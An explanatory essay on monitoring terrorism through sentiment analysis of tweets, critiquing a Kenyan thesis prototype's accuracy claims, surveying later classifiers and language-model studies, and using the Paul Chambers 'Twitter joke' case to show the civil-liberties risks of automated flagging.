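# Monitoring terrorism through sentiment analysis of social media: speed, data access and civil liberties

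## The proposal and the assumptions behind it

Monitoring terrorism through sentiment analysis of social media means using software to sort public posts, most often tweets, by the feeling they express, so that police or intelligence officers can use the results to look for terrorist activity. Researchers and governments have proposed versions of this since the early 2010s. Armed groups use social platforms to recruit, raise money, spread propaganda and claim attacks, and bystanders write about attacks as they happen, so some evidence of terrorism is public. Officers cannot read every post, and proponents hope that software can pick out the ones worth reading.

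Lucas Ngoge (2016) made the case for this kind of monitoring in *Real-Time Sentiment Analysis for Detection of Terrorist Activities in Kenya*, a master's thesis at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Ngoge called Kenya's existing methods of detection "untimely" and wrote that bureaucracy kept the intelligence and security agencies from sharing information. The thesis also described the Anti-Terrorism Police Unit, which identifies and arrests suspects, as too small to counter a growing extremist minority, and said some security personnel colluded with the groups they should have pursued. Ngoge added that human investigators made more mistakes and took longer as crimes grew more complex, which gave suspects time to destroy evidence and escape arrest.

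A program that sorts tweets would address only some of these complaints. It could shorten the analysis and perhaps give two agencies the same map. It would not affect collusion, and its alerts would go to the same small unit.

The complaint that analysis is too slow is older than Twitter. In *Crime Data Mining*, Chen, Chung, Xu and colleagues (2004) made that complaint about crime analysis in general, after years of work with the Tucson and Phoenix police on software that searches the departments' own files. Tucson's database alone held about 1.3 million records of suspects and criminals. In one test, the researchers built a network of suspects from 272 incident summaries. Three experts from the Tucson department compared it with what they knew of local gangs, confirmed its groupings, and thought such a system could bring out knowledge that takes many hours to find by hand. Ngoge applied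 the same diagnosis and the same promise of saved hours to very different material, messages that members of the public write about anything they like.

### How crime analysts look for patterns

Crime analysts are police staff, some of them civilians, who look for links between offences. Ngoge describes three ways they do this. *Identifying Crime Patterns*, a training article from IADLEST, an American association of police training directors, gives worked examples of all three.

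The most laborious method is reading incident reports. Suppose someone breaks into a hair salon at night, forces the till, takes $400 and smears conditioner over the mirrors. The analyst reads the report and then searches the files for similar cases: business burglaries in the same district over the past three months, say, or burglaries with pointless vandalism over the past three years. The analyst then judges from experience and knowledge of the area whether the similar cases amount to a pattern, as there is no formula for deciding this.

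Threshold analysis looks for unusual volume. The analyst calculates how far the present count of some crime in an area lies from its average, in standard deviations, which describe how much the count normally varies. In IADLEST's example, one district averages 20 car thefts each January, with a standard deviation of 4. This January it has 31, which is (31 − 20) / 4 = 2.75 standard deviations above average, enough for the analyst to look more closely at the individual thefts. The method misses small series, because three linked robberies can go unnoticed in a large normal count. It also produces false alarms, as Christopher Bruce warns in *Identifying Crime Patterns* (2024), a set of training slides that shares the older article's title.

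Mapping means marking where offences happened and looking for clusters. It catches only geographic patterns, and the analyst still has to read the reports behind a cluster to see whether the offences have anything else in common. People also see shapes that clustering programs can overlook, such as IADLEST's example of a series of housebreaks around a lake.

Ngoge writes that this work is useful only if analysts have real-time access to incident reports and scan them daily. The thesis credits this rule to Kester's (2013) *Visualization and Analysis of Geographical Crime Patterns Using Formal Concept Analysis*, a paper on diagrams showing which places share which types of crime. The IADLEST article states the rule in almost the same words and explains it. An analyst can confidently assert that a pattern exists only after a certain number of incidents, and each day's delay in spotting it after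 that can mean another victim. If the third burglary in a series is reported at midnight, the analyst should spot the pattern soon after arriving the next morning.

"Real time" in this setting therefore means overnight, and the material analysts scan is police reports. They read these daily, but IADLEST suggests mapping perhaps once a week and threshold analysis perhaps once a month. Practice has changed less than one might expect. According to *About Crime Analysis*, from the International Association of Crime Analysts (IACA), analysts review all police reports every day. IACA's *Introduction to Tactical Crime Analysis* (2024) includes social media, along with phone records and criminal histories, as background on particular people, but incident data remains the primary source. Bruce lists several attempts to automate the search for patterns, including the New York police's Patternizer,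 and adds that no system has won wide acceptance.

According to Ngoge, Kenyan police cannot rely on files of crime reports. Many crimes go unreported because villages and communities settle them by other means, and the reliability of police records is also in question. The government tried to encourage reporting by giving mobile phones to people in Isiolo and placing drop boxes for tip-offs in Kibera, but Ngoge judges that neither scheme achieved much. Tweets look attractive by comparison because people write them unprompted and without going to a police station. In the Kenyan prototype, a program replaces the analyst who reads each report, and a map of tweets replaces the pin map.

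Each report in a police file describes something that somebody already thought was a matter for the police. Nearly all tweets concern something else, so a monitor that uses tweets instead must first find the few that are relevant.

### Classifiers, sentiment, precision and recall

A classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. An e-mail filter, for example, sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam". The designer chooses the classes, and the program can return nothing else, so a spam filter cannot mark a message as a threat.

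Sentiment analysis classifies text by the feeling it expresses, usually as positive, negative or neutral. "What a lovely morning in Mombasa" is positive, "the traffic today is a disgrace" is negative, and "the match starts at four" is neutral. Ngoge's prototype uses these three standard classes. The technique suits product reviews, where the seller wants to know how the customer feels. According to the *Managing Threats Project Report*, a study of British policing, commercial firms develop most of the tools that British police use on open sources, often with marketing in mind. That may help explain why counter-terrorism adopted a measure of feeling rather than of some other property of a tweet.

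Precision is the share of flagged items that the program was right to flag. Recall is the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag. Suppose 1,000 tweets include 40 from witnesses to an attack. A program flags 50 tweets, and 20 of those come from witnesses. Its precision is 20/50, or 40%, and its recall is 20/40, or 50%. The other 30 flagged tweets are false positives, harmless posts that the program flagged by mistake, and the 20 witnesses it missed are false negatives. In symbols, with TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

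- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)

It is easy to raise either number alone. A program that flags all 1,000 tweets has a recall of 100% and a precision of 4%. A program that flags a single tweet and happens to be right has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.5%. Anyone who quotes one figure without the other has said very little about the program. (Ngoge gives the same formulas but explains precision as the closeness of measured values to each other. That is what the word means for a laboratory instrument, and it is a different quantity.)

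### Three jobs under one name

Advocates of social-media monitoring tend to promise several separate things at once. Ngoge writes of "identification, detection and prevention" of terrorist activities. *Mapping of Terrorist Activities in Kenya using Sentiment Analysis*, a shorter paper by Ngoge and Orero on the same prototype, lists tracking instead of prevention. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK think-tank advocates a central hub for police social media intelligence*, a report by the British think tank Demos described analytics tools helping police to spot events, reconstruct networks and gauge public attitudes.

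One task is noticing an attack under way, which researchers call event detection. The sign is usually a change in the flow of posts, such as a sudden burst of messages about gunfire from one part of a city. Sometimes the attackers themselves post, as the Somali armed group al-Shabaab did when it commented live on Twitter during the 2013 attack on Nairobi's Westgate mall.

Monitoring the public's reaction to an event starts once everybody knows it has happened. In May 2013 two men killed a British soldier in Woolwich, in south-east London. Jamie Bartlett and Carl Miller of Demos collected almost 20,000 tweets from that week that tagged @MetPoliceUK, the account of London's police. Russell Webster recounts that they analysed what people shared, when they shared it and how useful the information was. They wanted to know whether police could get any value from the surge of tweets in real time,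 during a major incident.

Identifying people before they attack is the most ambitious of the three aims. The output is an account or a name, and no event has happened yet. Ngoge's hope that the prototype will expose terrorist networks and their structure falls under this aim, although he switches between it and the others without saying so.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for monitoring runs like this:

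1. Posts that bear on terrorism are public, and they appear early.
2. A classifier can tell these posts from all the others.
3. The monitor, meaning the police force or agency that runs the system, can obtain them in time.
4. Someone can act on the result.
5. The benefit outweighs the errors and the intrusion.

If all five assumptions hold, the authority has a good reason to run the system. Ngoge does not list them, but most appear in the thesis. Ngoge argues that terrorists favour Twitter because it is free, reliable and popular with their audience. The prototype is an attempt at the classifier and takes its tweets from a live connection to Twitter. Officers receive a report with graphs and maps and decide for themselves whether to investigate further. Ngoge gives the least space to weighing benefit against harm. A short passage on common problems describes the use of personal data in opinion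 mining as a violation of privacy, but Ngoge does not weigh this against the expected gain.

The system helps with an attack only if the premises about early posts, sorting, access and action all hold, so their success rates multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of attacks give rise to early public posts, that the classifier finds the posts in 70% of those cases, that they reach the monitor in time in 70% of the cases left, and that officers can do something useful in 70% of what remains. The system then helps with 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, of all attacks, so a system that does fairly well at every step still fails to help with about three attacks in four. Weighing the benefit against the errors and the intrusion also requires a value judgement, because two people who agree on every figure can still disagree about how many wrongful interrogations an hour's warning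 is worth.

Whether a post is early also depends on when the police would otherwise have learned of the attack. A tweet that appears four minutes after an explosion is early if the first emergency call comes after ten minutes, and late if it comes after one. The proposal works only if posts inform the police sooner than any other source would.

Each premise means something different for each monitoring task, so evidence for one task does not carry over to another. Detecting an attack under way requires posts from witnesses or attackers within minutes, a classifier that can tell a real explosion from a film, a joke or a football match, and a control room that can send people out at once. It hardly matters who wrote the posts, and the typical error is an unnecessary call-out.

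Following public reaction requires much less speed, data and accuracy. The posts come after the event and only have to arrive soon enough for a police press officer to answer a rumour. A representative sample is enough. The classifier can be wrong about many posts, provided its mistakes cancel out. If 400 of 1,000 tweets are angry, and the program misses 80 of them but counts 80 calm ones as angry, it misclassifies 160 tweets but still reports the correct total of 400.

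Errors do not cancel out when the aim is to identify people before they attack, because each mistake concerns a particular person. This use also assumes that future attackers post publicly before the act, and that their posts differ detectably from those of people who are merely angry or devout. Speed matters less, since the warning period may last weeks, but monitoring may require a person's history as well as the latest message. Acting on the result is also harder. Officers can respond to an explosion without proving who wrote about it, whereas Ngoge concedes that it is very difficult to know what threshold of words would support a prosecution. The intrusion is also much greater, and British police practice already reflects this. According to the *Managing Threats Project Report*, police interpret the law on surveillance powers as restricting repeated viewing of the same profile and how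 long they may keep the data.

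## How a sentiment classifier sorts tweets about terrorism

The Kenyan prototype sorts tweets using two lists of words and arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Later researchers replaced the lists with programs that learn from labelled examples, and more recently with language models that follow written instructions. Some published scores now exceed 99%, though mostly on tweets the researchers had selected beforehand.

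### The Kenyan prototype step by step

The prototype first connects to Twitter's live feed and requests tweets that contain chosen keywords. Ngoge's examples include "gun", "bomb", "kill", "attack", "Allah" and "kaffir" (a hostile word for a non-Muslim), but also everyday verbs such as "claim", "defend" and "protect". For each matching tweet, a database stores the text, the time, and the sender's place and coordinates. Seven days of collection yielded 346 tweets, about 49 a day.

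Ngoge describes all 346 tweets as related to terrorism, but the samples in the thesis include a video of an elephant and a complaint about grabbed government land. Neither contains any of the keywords he lists, so he probably searched for "Kenya" as well.

A second program cleans the text. It changes capitals to lower case, replaces every link with the word "url" and every username with a single placeholder, and removes hash signs, retweet marks and extra spaces. "Bomb", "BOMB" and "#bomb" then all match the same entry in a list.

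The classifier uses a list of 2,084 positive words and a list of 4,269 negative ones, which Ngoge built from an online thesaurus. He stored synonyms and antonyms of terrorism-related words as negative, and words unrelated to terrorism as positive. The negative list is therefore largely a vocabulary of terrorism, and the score measures topic at least as much as feeling.

The program breaks a tweet into single words and ignores their order and grammar, an approach called "bag of words". It adds each word's weight to a total if the word is on the positive list and subtracts it if the word is on the negative list. It then labels the tweet positive if the total is above zero, negative if it is below zero, and neutral if it is zero.

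Ngoge lists scores for several tweets from March 2016. "Elephant rescued from a well in Kenya" gets +2. The thesis does not show which words matched, but "rescued" is a likely match, and the second point may come from "well". In this tweet "well" means a hole in the ground, but a program that looks up words one at a time could easily count it as praise.

A tweet reporting that the US had bombed al-Shabaab "terror camps" and killed over 150 terrorists scores −2. It contains "bombs", "terror", "killing" and "terrorists", which would total −4 at one point each, so the word list may lack some of these forms, or a positive word such as "graduation" may have raised the total. "Terror fight needs multifacet strategy" scores −1, although its author wants terrorism defeated. The complaint about the land scores 0.

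The last step puts each tweet on a map, with a red marker for negative, green for positive and yellow for neutral. The markers show where the senders were, not "the patterns and trends of terrorist activities in Kenya", as Ngoge writes. The tweet about the American bombs carries the coordinates of Embu, a town in central Kenya, but the camp was in Somalia. Its red marker would lead an officer to someone who had been reading the news, not to the camp. Even the senders' locations are uncertain. The "terror fight" tweet has no location in one of the thesis's tables and the coordinates of Kakamega, in western Kenya, in another.

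### Checking the reported 73%

The prototype classed 275 of the 346 tweets as negative (79.5%), 51 as neutral (14.7%) and 20 as positive (5.8%). The study's design made the high share of negative tweets close to inevitable, though Ngoge presents it as a finding. He collected tweets by searching for words like "bomb" and "kill", then scored them against a list of negative words that included the same kinds of terms, so many tweets lost a point for the search term alone.

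Ngoge reports that the program put 73% of all tweets in the right class (its accuracy), with a precision of 60% and a recall of 15%. He had set 50% as the lowest acceptable accuracy, and he concludes that the prototype is fit to classify live tweets. The thesis includes a confusion matrix, a table comparing the program's answers with the right ones, but it omits the counts, most of which can be worked out.

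Precision and recall describe a single class, and the thesis does not name the class. Its figures of 60% precision and 15% recall fit the positive class. If 60% of the 20 tweets classified as positive were right, that would be 12 tweets, and 15% recall would mean that the set held 12 / 0.15 = 80 truly positive tweets. The figures cannot describe the negative class, because 60% of the 275 tweets classified as negative is 165, which would mean 165 / 0.15 = 1,100 truly negative tweets in a set of only 346.

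| | Program answered positive | Program answered negative or neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Truly negative or neutral | 8 | 258 | 266 |
| Total | 20 | 326 | 346 |

On these counts the program classified 12 + 258 = 270 tweets correctly, which is 78%, not 73%. The difference might come from the program confusing negative and neutral tweets. About 17 such mistakes would lower the three-way accuracy to 73%.

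A program that never answers "positive" would be right on 266 of the 346 tweets, or 77%. The prototype is right on four more. But if the 73% refers to the two-way question in the table, as the formula in the thesis implies, the prototype does worse than that program.

The precision and recall also describe the wrong class for monitoring terrorism, since they measure how well the prototype finds cheerful or harmless tweets. Ngoge does not report how many of the tweets about terrorism the prototype found, or how many of its 275 negative tweets were related to terrorism.

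The same 346 tweets seem to have been used both to build the prototype and to test it. Ngoge describes them first as training data and later as the test set, and the four sample tweets have identical scores in the training data and results tables. Testing the program on its training data would give little idea of how it would handle new tweets.

### Classifiers that learn from labelled tweets

Ngoge chose which words counted against a tweet. A learned classifier calculates the weights from tweets that people have already sorted by hand. Naive Bayes is the simplest common type, and Ngoge explains it in the thesis although the prototype does not use it. For each class it computes

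P(class | tweet) ∝ P(class) × P(word 1 | class) × P(word 2 | class) × …

The left side is the probability that the tweet belongs to the class, given its words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program can compare classes by computing the right side for each one. P(class) is the share of all tweets that belong to the class, and P(word | class) is how often the word appears in tweets of that class.

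The tweet "heart attack" can serve as an example, with invented figures. People have sorted a set of tweets into two equal groups, one about terrorism and one about other things. "Attack" makes up 4% of the words in the terrorism group and 1% in the other group. "Heart" makes up 0.1% of the words in the terrorism group and 0.8% in the other.

- Terrorism: 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.00002
- Other: 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.008 = 0.00004

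For the tweet about a heart attack, the score for "other" is twice the score for "terrorism", so the probability that the tweet concerns terrorism is one in three, and the program files it under "other". A word list that included "attack" would have lowered the tweet's sentiment score even though the word came after "heart".

The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the probabilities as if words occurred independently, although words like "heart" and "attack" tend to appear together. Designers can reduce this problem by counting pairs or triples of neighbouring words as features. They also give every word a small minimum probability, because a word that never occurred in one class would otherwise reduce that class's score to zero.

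AL-Harbi and Kamsin (2021), in *An Effective Text Classifier using Machine Learning for Identifying Tweets' Polarity*, tested naive Bayes and four other learned classifiers on Arabic tweets. They collected 135,069 tweets through hashtags and kept 346, coincidentally the same number as Ngoge. Four experts, three of them teachers of Arabic, judged whether each tweet supported terrorism, and 146 did. Naive Bayes on single words reached an accuracy of 99.4%, which means two mistakes in 346. A support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, made one mistake when it used word triples. (Another table in the paper gives 89.24% for the same approach, without explaining the difference.)

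Before running any classifier, AL-Harbi and Kamsin removed about 389 of every 390 tweets. They dropped tweets unrelated to terrorism, repeats, incomplete tweets, tweets with only a link, and tweets from news accounts that reported events without taking a side. A news report of a bombing shares much of its vocabulary with a message celebrating the bombing, so this filtering removed some of the hardest tweets to classify. Anyone who ran the classifier on live tweets would have to do the same filtering first, and the 99.4% figure does not measure that step.

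A Kenyan study, *Effectiveness of Social Media Analytics Counterterrorism Technology (SMACT) on Terrorism Containment Rates* (Biwott, Muruiki and Too, 2024), reached almost the same figure. The researchers aimed to evaluate monitoring for the beach resorts of Lamu County, but they used a ready-made set of 9,572 tweets from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, rather than collecting tweets there. They selected 5,840 of these using twenty keywords and word stems, most often "terror" (30% of the sample), "attack" (14%) and "kill" (12%). They trained the classifier on 80% of the sample and tested it on the remaining 1,168 tweets.

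Naive Bayes was right on 99% of these tweets, while a recurrent neural network, a more complex program, was right on 77%. The network found 93% of the class that the paper calls positive but only 51% of the negative class. Naive Bayes's better result is not very surprising, because a simpler method can beat a neural network when there are only a few thousand examples to learn from. For monitoring, the labels matter more than the difference in accuracy. Biwott and colleagues write of positive and negative sentiment, but the labels in the downloaded data are "terrorism" and "counterterrorism". The classifier learned to separate two kinds of tweets about terrorism and had no class for tweets on other subjects, such as football.

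### Word vectors and neural networks

Naive Bayes treats "bomb" and "explosive" as unrelated words. Word vectors address this by representing each word as a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. A program reads a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until it can predict a word from its neighbours. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, so a classifier can apply what it learns about one to the other. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

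A neural network can then take the vectors as input. It is a chain of calculations with many adjustable weights, which training changes until the network's outputs match the labels. A recurrent network processes the words in order and keeps a running summary of them, so "not" can change the effect of a later word.

*Sentiment Analysis Model for Detection of Radicalization on Twitter* (Oluoch, 2020), a later thesis from Ngoge's university, combined the two techniques and reported 95% accuracy. The radical examples were about 17,000 tweets from more than 100 fans of Islamic State. For the non-radical examples, Oluoch took about 17,000 tweets from a general collection that its makers had labelled as positive, assuming that a cheerful tweet is unlikely to be radical.

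The two halves therefore differ in several ways. One came from supporters of an armed group writing about a war after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and the other came from unconnected people posting cheerful tweets several years earlier. A program could score well by recognising talk of war, or cheerfulness, without learning anything about radicalism. The word vectors have the same bias. Oluoch found that the word most similar to "attack" was "coalition", presumably because Islamic State's supporters wrote so much about the coalition that was bombing it.

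Oluoch also tried the network, a support vector machine and naive Bayes on four test sentences. All three had scored around 95% on the main test. The network classified all four sentences correctly. Naive Bayes got only one right, and classed "Saying the word radical doesn't make you radical" as radical. The support vector machine missed a sentence that wished readers a good day and urged them to support the jihad. Four sentences prove little, but they show that models with similar accuracy on the same test can make different errors.

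Lane and colleagues, who work for the British defence firm QinetiQ, represented whole sentences as vectors. They took 839 quotations by 48 people from Wikiquote, a public collection. Three raters judged 681 of them centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist. With single words as features, the classifier recognised 94% of the centrist quotations but mislabelled many of the others as centrist. With sentence vectors, a classifier that only had to pick out the terrorist quotations found 97% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest.

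A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent across 811 quotations produced about 41 false alarms, against about 27 correct finds. Roughly three in five flagged quotations were therefore harmless or merely extremist. Politicians' quotations represented the general public, which also made the task easier, because typical centrist words came from British politics while typical terrorist words referred to the twin towers. The researchers appear to have split the data by quotation, not by speaker, so the program could have been trained on some of Osama bin Laden's quotations and tested on others.

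Classifiers score lower on more realistic material. For *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024), Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues assembled about 7,800 posts, mostly far-right or jihadist, in English, French and Arabic from platforms including Facebook, Twitter, Telegram and 4chan. A contractor graded each post on a five-step scale for how strongly it called for action. The researchers then further trained a network that had already been trained on 200 million tweets.

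F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Ngoge's prototype would have an F1 of 24%. The network's F1, averaged over the five grades, was 65% in English, 66% in French and 59% in Arabic. Grading on five steps is harder than answering yes or no, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 99% results.

Riabi and colleagues also asked two trained linguists to grade posts again. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the graders scored 0.13 on the English calls for action and 0.43 on the French. When the researchers tested the same French classifier against labels that combined all three graders' views, its score fell from 66% to 50%. When graders disagree this much, a classifier's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels the researchers use.

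### From a selected test set to a live stream

In the naive Bayes formula, P(class) is the probability of each class before the words of the tweet are considered. In the earlier invented example, "attack" makes up 4% of the words in terrorism tweets and 1% of the words in others. If the two kinds of tweet are equally common, a tweet consisting only of "attack" has a 4 in 5 chance of being about terrorism.

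If one tweet in a hundred concerns terrorism, the two products become 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the chance drops to about 4%. The word is as informative as before, but far more of the tweets containing it are now harmless. A classifier trained on a half-and-half set will flag far too many tweets in such a stream. Its owner can correct P(class), but the classifier will then need much stronger evidence to flag a tweet and will miss more tweets about terrorism. In a real stream, the share of tweets about terrorism would be far below one in a hundred.

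Keyword selection can also exclude relevant tweets before classification. A tweet such as "everybody run, they are inside the mall" contains none of the keywords that Ngoge lists, so the collecting program would never fetch it and the study could not count it as a miss. Recall in such a study is the share of relevant tweets found among those that passed the keyword search. Recall for the whole stream must be lower unless the search caught every relevant tweet.

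Removing irrelevant tweets by hand makes the test too easy, because the classifier no longer has to sort the jokes, film reviews and football reports that happen to contain "shot" or "attack".

Language also varies between collections. In *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024), a classifier trained on one collection and tested on held-back posts from the same collection reached F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.93 on six of ten collections. When it was tested on the other nine collections instead, its performance depended on which one it had been trained on. According to *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024), extremist vocabulary also changes over time, so a classifier trained on posts from one period may not recognise the vocabulary of the next. The paper also warns that researchers often verify collections of extremist posts only in part,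 or not at all, so some posts labelled extremist are harmless.

A fairer test would run the classifier on a random sample of tweets from a stream and have people check the results. This takes a lot of work with a learned classifier, which first needs thousands of labelled examples. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, need no examples of the particular task, and researchers have recently used them for something close to this test.

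### Language models with written instructions

A large language model has already learned from a very large amount of text. The user writes a definition, adds the post and asks for a yes or no. Changing the classifier means editing a paragraph, whereas Ngoge would have had to revise a list of 6,353 words.

The wording of the request has a large effect on a model's results. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the slang of two online forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. For each forum, experts had decided which of 3,050 words were in-group slang. The best model reached an F1 of 64.4% on Stormfront words and 80.0% on Incels words. Giving it full instructions instead of a bare definition raised its scores by about ten points. Adding example posts helped most models find more of the slang, but also led them to mislabel more ordinary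 words.

Models also got meanings wrong. One model took the Incels phrase "going ER" to mean extreme distress or rage, but it means killing women as the mass murderer Elliot Rodger did. The model misread a threat of violence, as a human reader from outside the forum probably would have.

Following a rule about intention is harder than spotting offensive words. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models one rule at a time, about either surface language, the writer's harmful intention or practical instructions for doing harm. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted words under the surface-language rule and to miss concealed hostility under the intention rule.

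On a large collection of online comments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged harmful intention correctly 92% of the time but found only 25% of the comments that had it. Its overall accuracy was still high because most comments were harmless. On another collection it found 80% of the comments with harmful intention, so the weakness varies with the material. The researchers took the correct answers from another model's scores and a set of fixed rules, which they checked against human judgements on a sample.

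Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) came closest to the fairer test in *Beyond the pale*. To find out how much extremist writing is in language models' training data, they drew 200,000 documents at random from Dolma, an open collection of training text taken mostly from the web, without filtering by keyword or balancing the sample. They asked four models whether each document was extremist, trying the British government's definition and two from researchers in the field.

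The number of flagged documents depended heavily on the model and the definition. Llama 3.3, using a definition centred on hostility between an in-group and an out-group, flagged 1,356 documents. Gemma 4, using the British government's definition, flagged 195. GPT-4o mini then rechecked all the flagged documents and confirmed 286 of Llama's 1,356 and 150 of Gemma's 195.

Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had accepted, ten for each definition. She judged 10 of the 30 extremist. Another 6 were hate speech without an extremist argument, and 4 were news articles about extremism or terrorism, the kind of text that AL-Harbi and Kamsin had removed before their test. Four more were political discussions from outside Europe and North America that she could not classify without knowing the local context. The British definition did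 best, with 5 of its 10 documents judged extremist.

About one in three of the documents that both models flagged was extremist, or about half if hate speech counts as well. The sample was only thirty documents, and these were web pages, which are longer than tweets. The researchers chose models small enough to run on one or two graphics processors, so the best models of 2026 might well do better. They did not estimate how many extremist documents the models missed because, by their account, only about 1 in 2,000 documents is extremist or hateful, and finding the missed ones would have meant rereading far too many others.

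## Why negative sentiment is not a sign of terrorism

Ngoge's prototype puts a red marker on the map for every negative tweet, as if negative sentiment were a sign of terrorism. Fadel and Öz (2020) made that assumption explicit in *A Sentiment Analysis Model for Terrorist Attacks Reviews on Twitter*. They collected 96,679 English tweets posted after nine attacks in 2017 and attributed the negative ones to terrorist supporters and the positive ones to non-supporters.

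People who write about an attack are mostly appalled by it. After the attack at the Finsbury Park mosque in London, the British MP Wera Hobhouse tweeted that her heart went out to the victims and called it an attack on shared values. The word list Fadel and Öz used gave the tweet a score of −1.725, because "victims", "terror" and "attack" (which appears twice) are all negative words. After they set the scores of several dozen such words to zero, the tweet's score rose to +1.075.

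The correction works for Hobhouse because she also used warm words such as "heart" and "shared", but it helps much less when someone is simply furious. Her word for the attack, "vicious", still counted 0.593 against her, and a tweet with two or three such words and no kind ones would still mark its author as a supporter of terrorism. The model's reported accuracy of 94.8% shows only that a learned classifier can imitate the word list, because the "right" answers came from that same list.

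### Five things a classifier might measure

A post's topic is what it is about, and its sentiment is the feeling it expresses. Its stance is whether the writer is for or against a named target, such as an armed group, regardless of sentiment. A threat announces harm that the writer or the writer's group will do, while incitement urges other people to do harm.

The posts in this table are invented, but they are of ordinary kinds.

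| Post | About terrorism? | Sentiment | Stance towards the attackers | Threat? | Incitement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bomb kills nine at bus station, police say" | Yes | Negative | None | No | No |
| "They killed my brother at the bus station. I can't stop crying" | Yes | Negative | Against | No | No |
| "Beautiful morning! God bless the lions of the bus station" | Yes, but only from context | Positive | For | No | Arguable |
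| "One more hour in this queue and I'm bombing the bank" | No | Negative | None | In form only | No |
| "'Kill them wherever you find them.' Sickening that anyone shares this" | Yes | Negative | Against | No | Only in the quotation |
| "Police beat my neighbour again. Thugs in uniform" | No | Negative | None | No | No |

A monitor that flags negative posts would flag people who are reporting an attack, mourning its victims, joking, condemning a statement they quote or criticising the police. It would miss someone cheerfully praising the bombers. Flagging positive posts instead would work no better, because it would pick up birthday greetings and football celebrations. These examples are extreme, and many real threats are angry, but so many harmless posts are angry too that anger hardly narrows the search.

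No other column is enough by itself. A topic classifier would group the mourner with the admirer. Stance separates the two, but someone can admire an armed group for years and never do anything for it. It is disputed whether the admirer's post is incitement, because the admirer praises a past attack without calling for another.

*Detection of Dangerous Events on Social Media* (Jamil, Pais and Cordeiro, 2022) argues that extreme negative sentiments are likely to turn into dangerous events. But the study it bases this on showed that software can distinguish extreme positive sentiment from everyday positive sentiment. The paper's example of a "sentiment-based dangerous event" is a retweet in which someone promises to leave if Donald Trump wins in 2020 and complains about a "hate-filled sewer".

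Researchers have also measured how loosely sentiment and stance are connected. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, write the two as functions:

- Sentiment(T) = positive, negative or neutral
- Stance(T, U | G) = favour, against or none

Sentiment can be measured from a text alone, but stance also requires a named target and can depend on who is writing. The survey examined 4,063 tweets that people had labelled for both, on subjects such as abortion, climate change and Hillary Clinton. The association between sentiment and stance was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

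An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019), found that over 56% of the tweets supporting a target were negative. One tweet called climate change the world's biggest "terror threat". Its author supported climate action, but a word list would have found little except threatening words in it. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), who built the labelled collection, found in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* that knowing a tweet's sentiment helps a program classify its stance but is not sufficient. None of these tweets concerned armed groups, but the same pattern probably applies to tweets that do, because people often support a cause by attacking its enemies.

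### The Twitter joke trial

In January 2010 Paul Chambers, a 26-year-old English finance supervisor, was waiting to fly from Doncaster's Robin Hood Airport to Belfast to see a woman he had met on Twitter. When he heard that the airport might close because of the weather, he told her he "had decided to resort to terrorism". After it closed, he tweeted that it had just over a week to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!"

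The England and Wales High Court judgment *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012) describes what followed. Chambers had about 600 followers, and nobody acted on the tweet for five days. Then an airport security manager, off duty at home, searched Twitter for mentions of the airport and found it. He could not tell whether it was a joke and passed it to his manager, who rated it "non-credible", partly because Chambers had used his own name and was due to fly soon. Procedure still required him to send it to the airport police. They took no action but referred it to South Yorkshire Police, whose officers arrested Chambers at work a week after the tweet.

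A police investigator later recorded that there was no evidence of anything beyond a foolish joke. The police took advice from prosecutors and charged Chambers anyway with sending a message "of a menacing character". Index on Censorship's *Twitter Joke Trial* (2012) dates his conviction to 2010. The Crown Court rejected his appeal in March 2011 and found the tweet "menacing per se". The High Court overturned the conviction on 27 July 2012.

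The High Court judges accepted that a message can be menacing even if the sender could never carry out the threat, as when a caller frightens a telephone operator. But a message is not menacing if its likely readers would brush it aside as a silly joke. The judges noted that Chambers had made himself easy to identify and had not sent the tweet to the airport. They thought its language and punctuation were inconsistent with a serious warning. They also found it hard to imagine a real bomber telling so many followers early enough for them to report it.

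A program that receives only the text of the tweet has no information about Chambers's ticket, his audience or their lack of alarm. The wording was not enough for human readers to agree either, since the Crown Court and the High Court drew opposite conclusions from it.

The case also weakens a common defence of automated monitoring, that a human will check every alert. The security manager's search did the same job as the keyword search in the Kenyan prototype, and the people who examined the result mostly judged it correctly. Chambers was still arrested, because each of them passed the tweet on. Human checking protects people only if someone in the chain has the authority to drop an alert and uses it.

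### Measuring support for Islamic State

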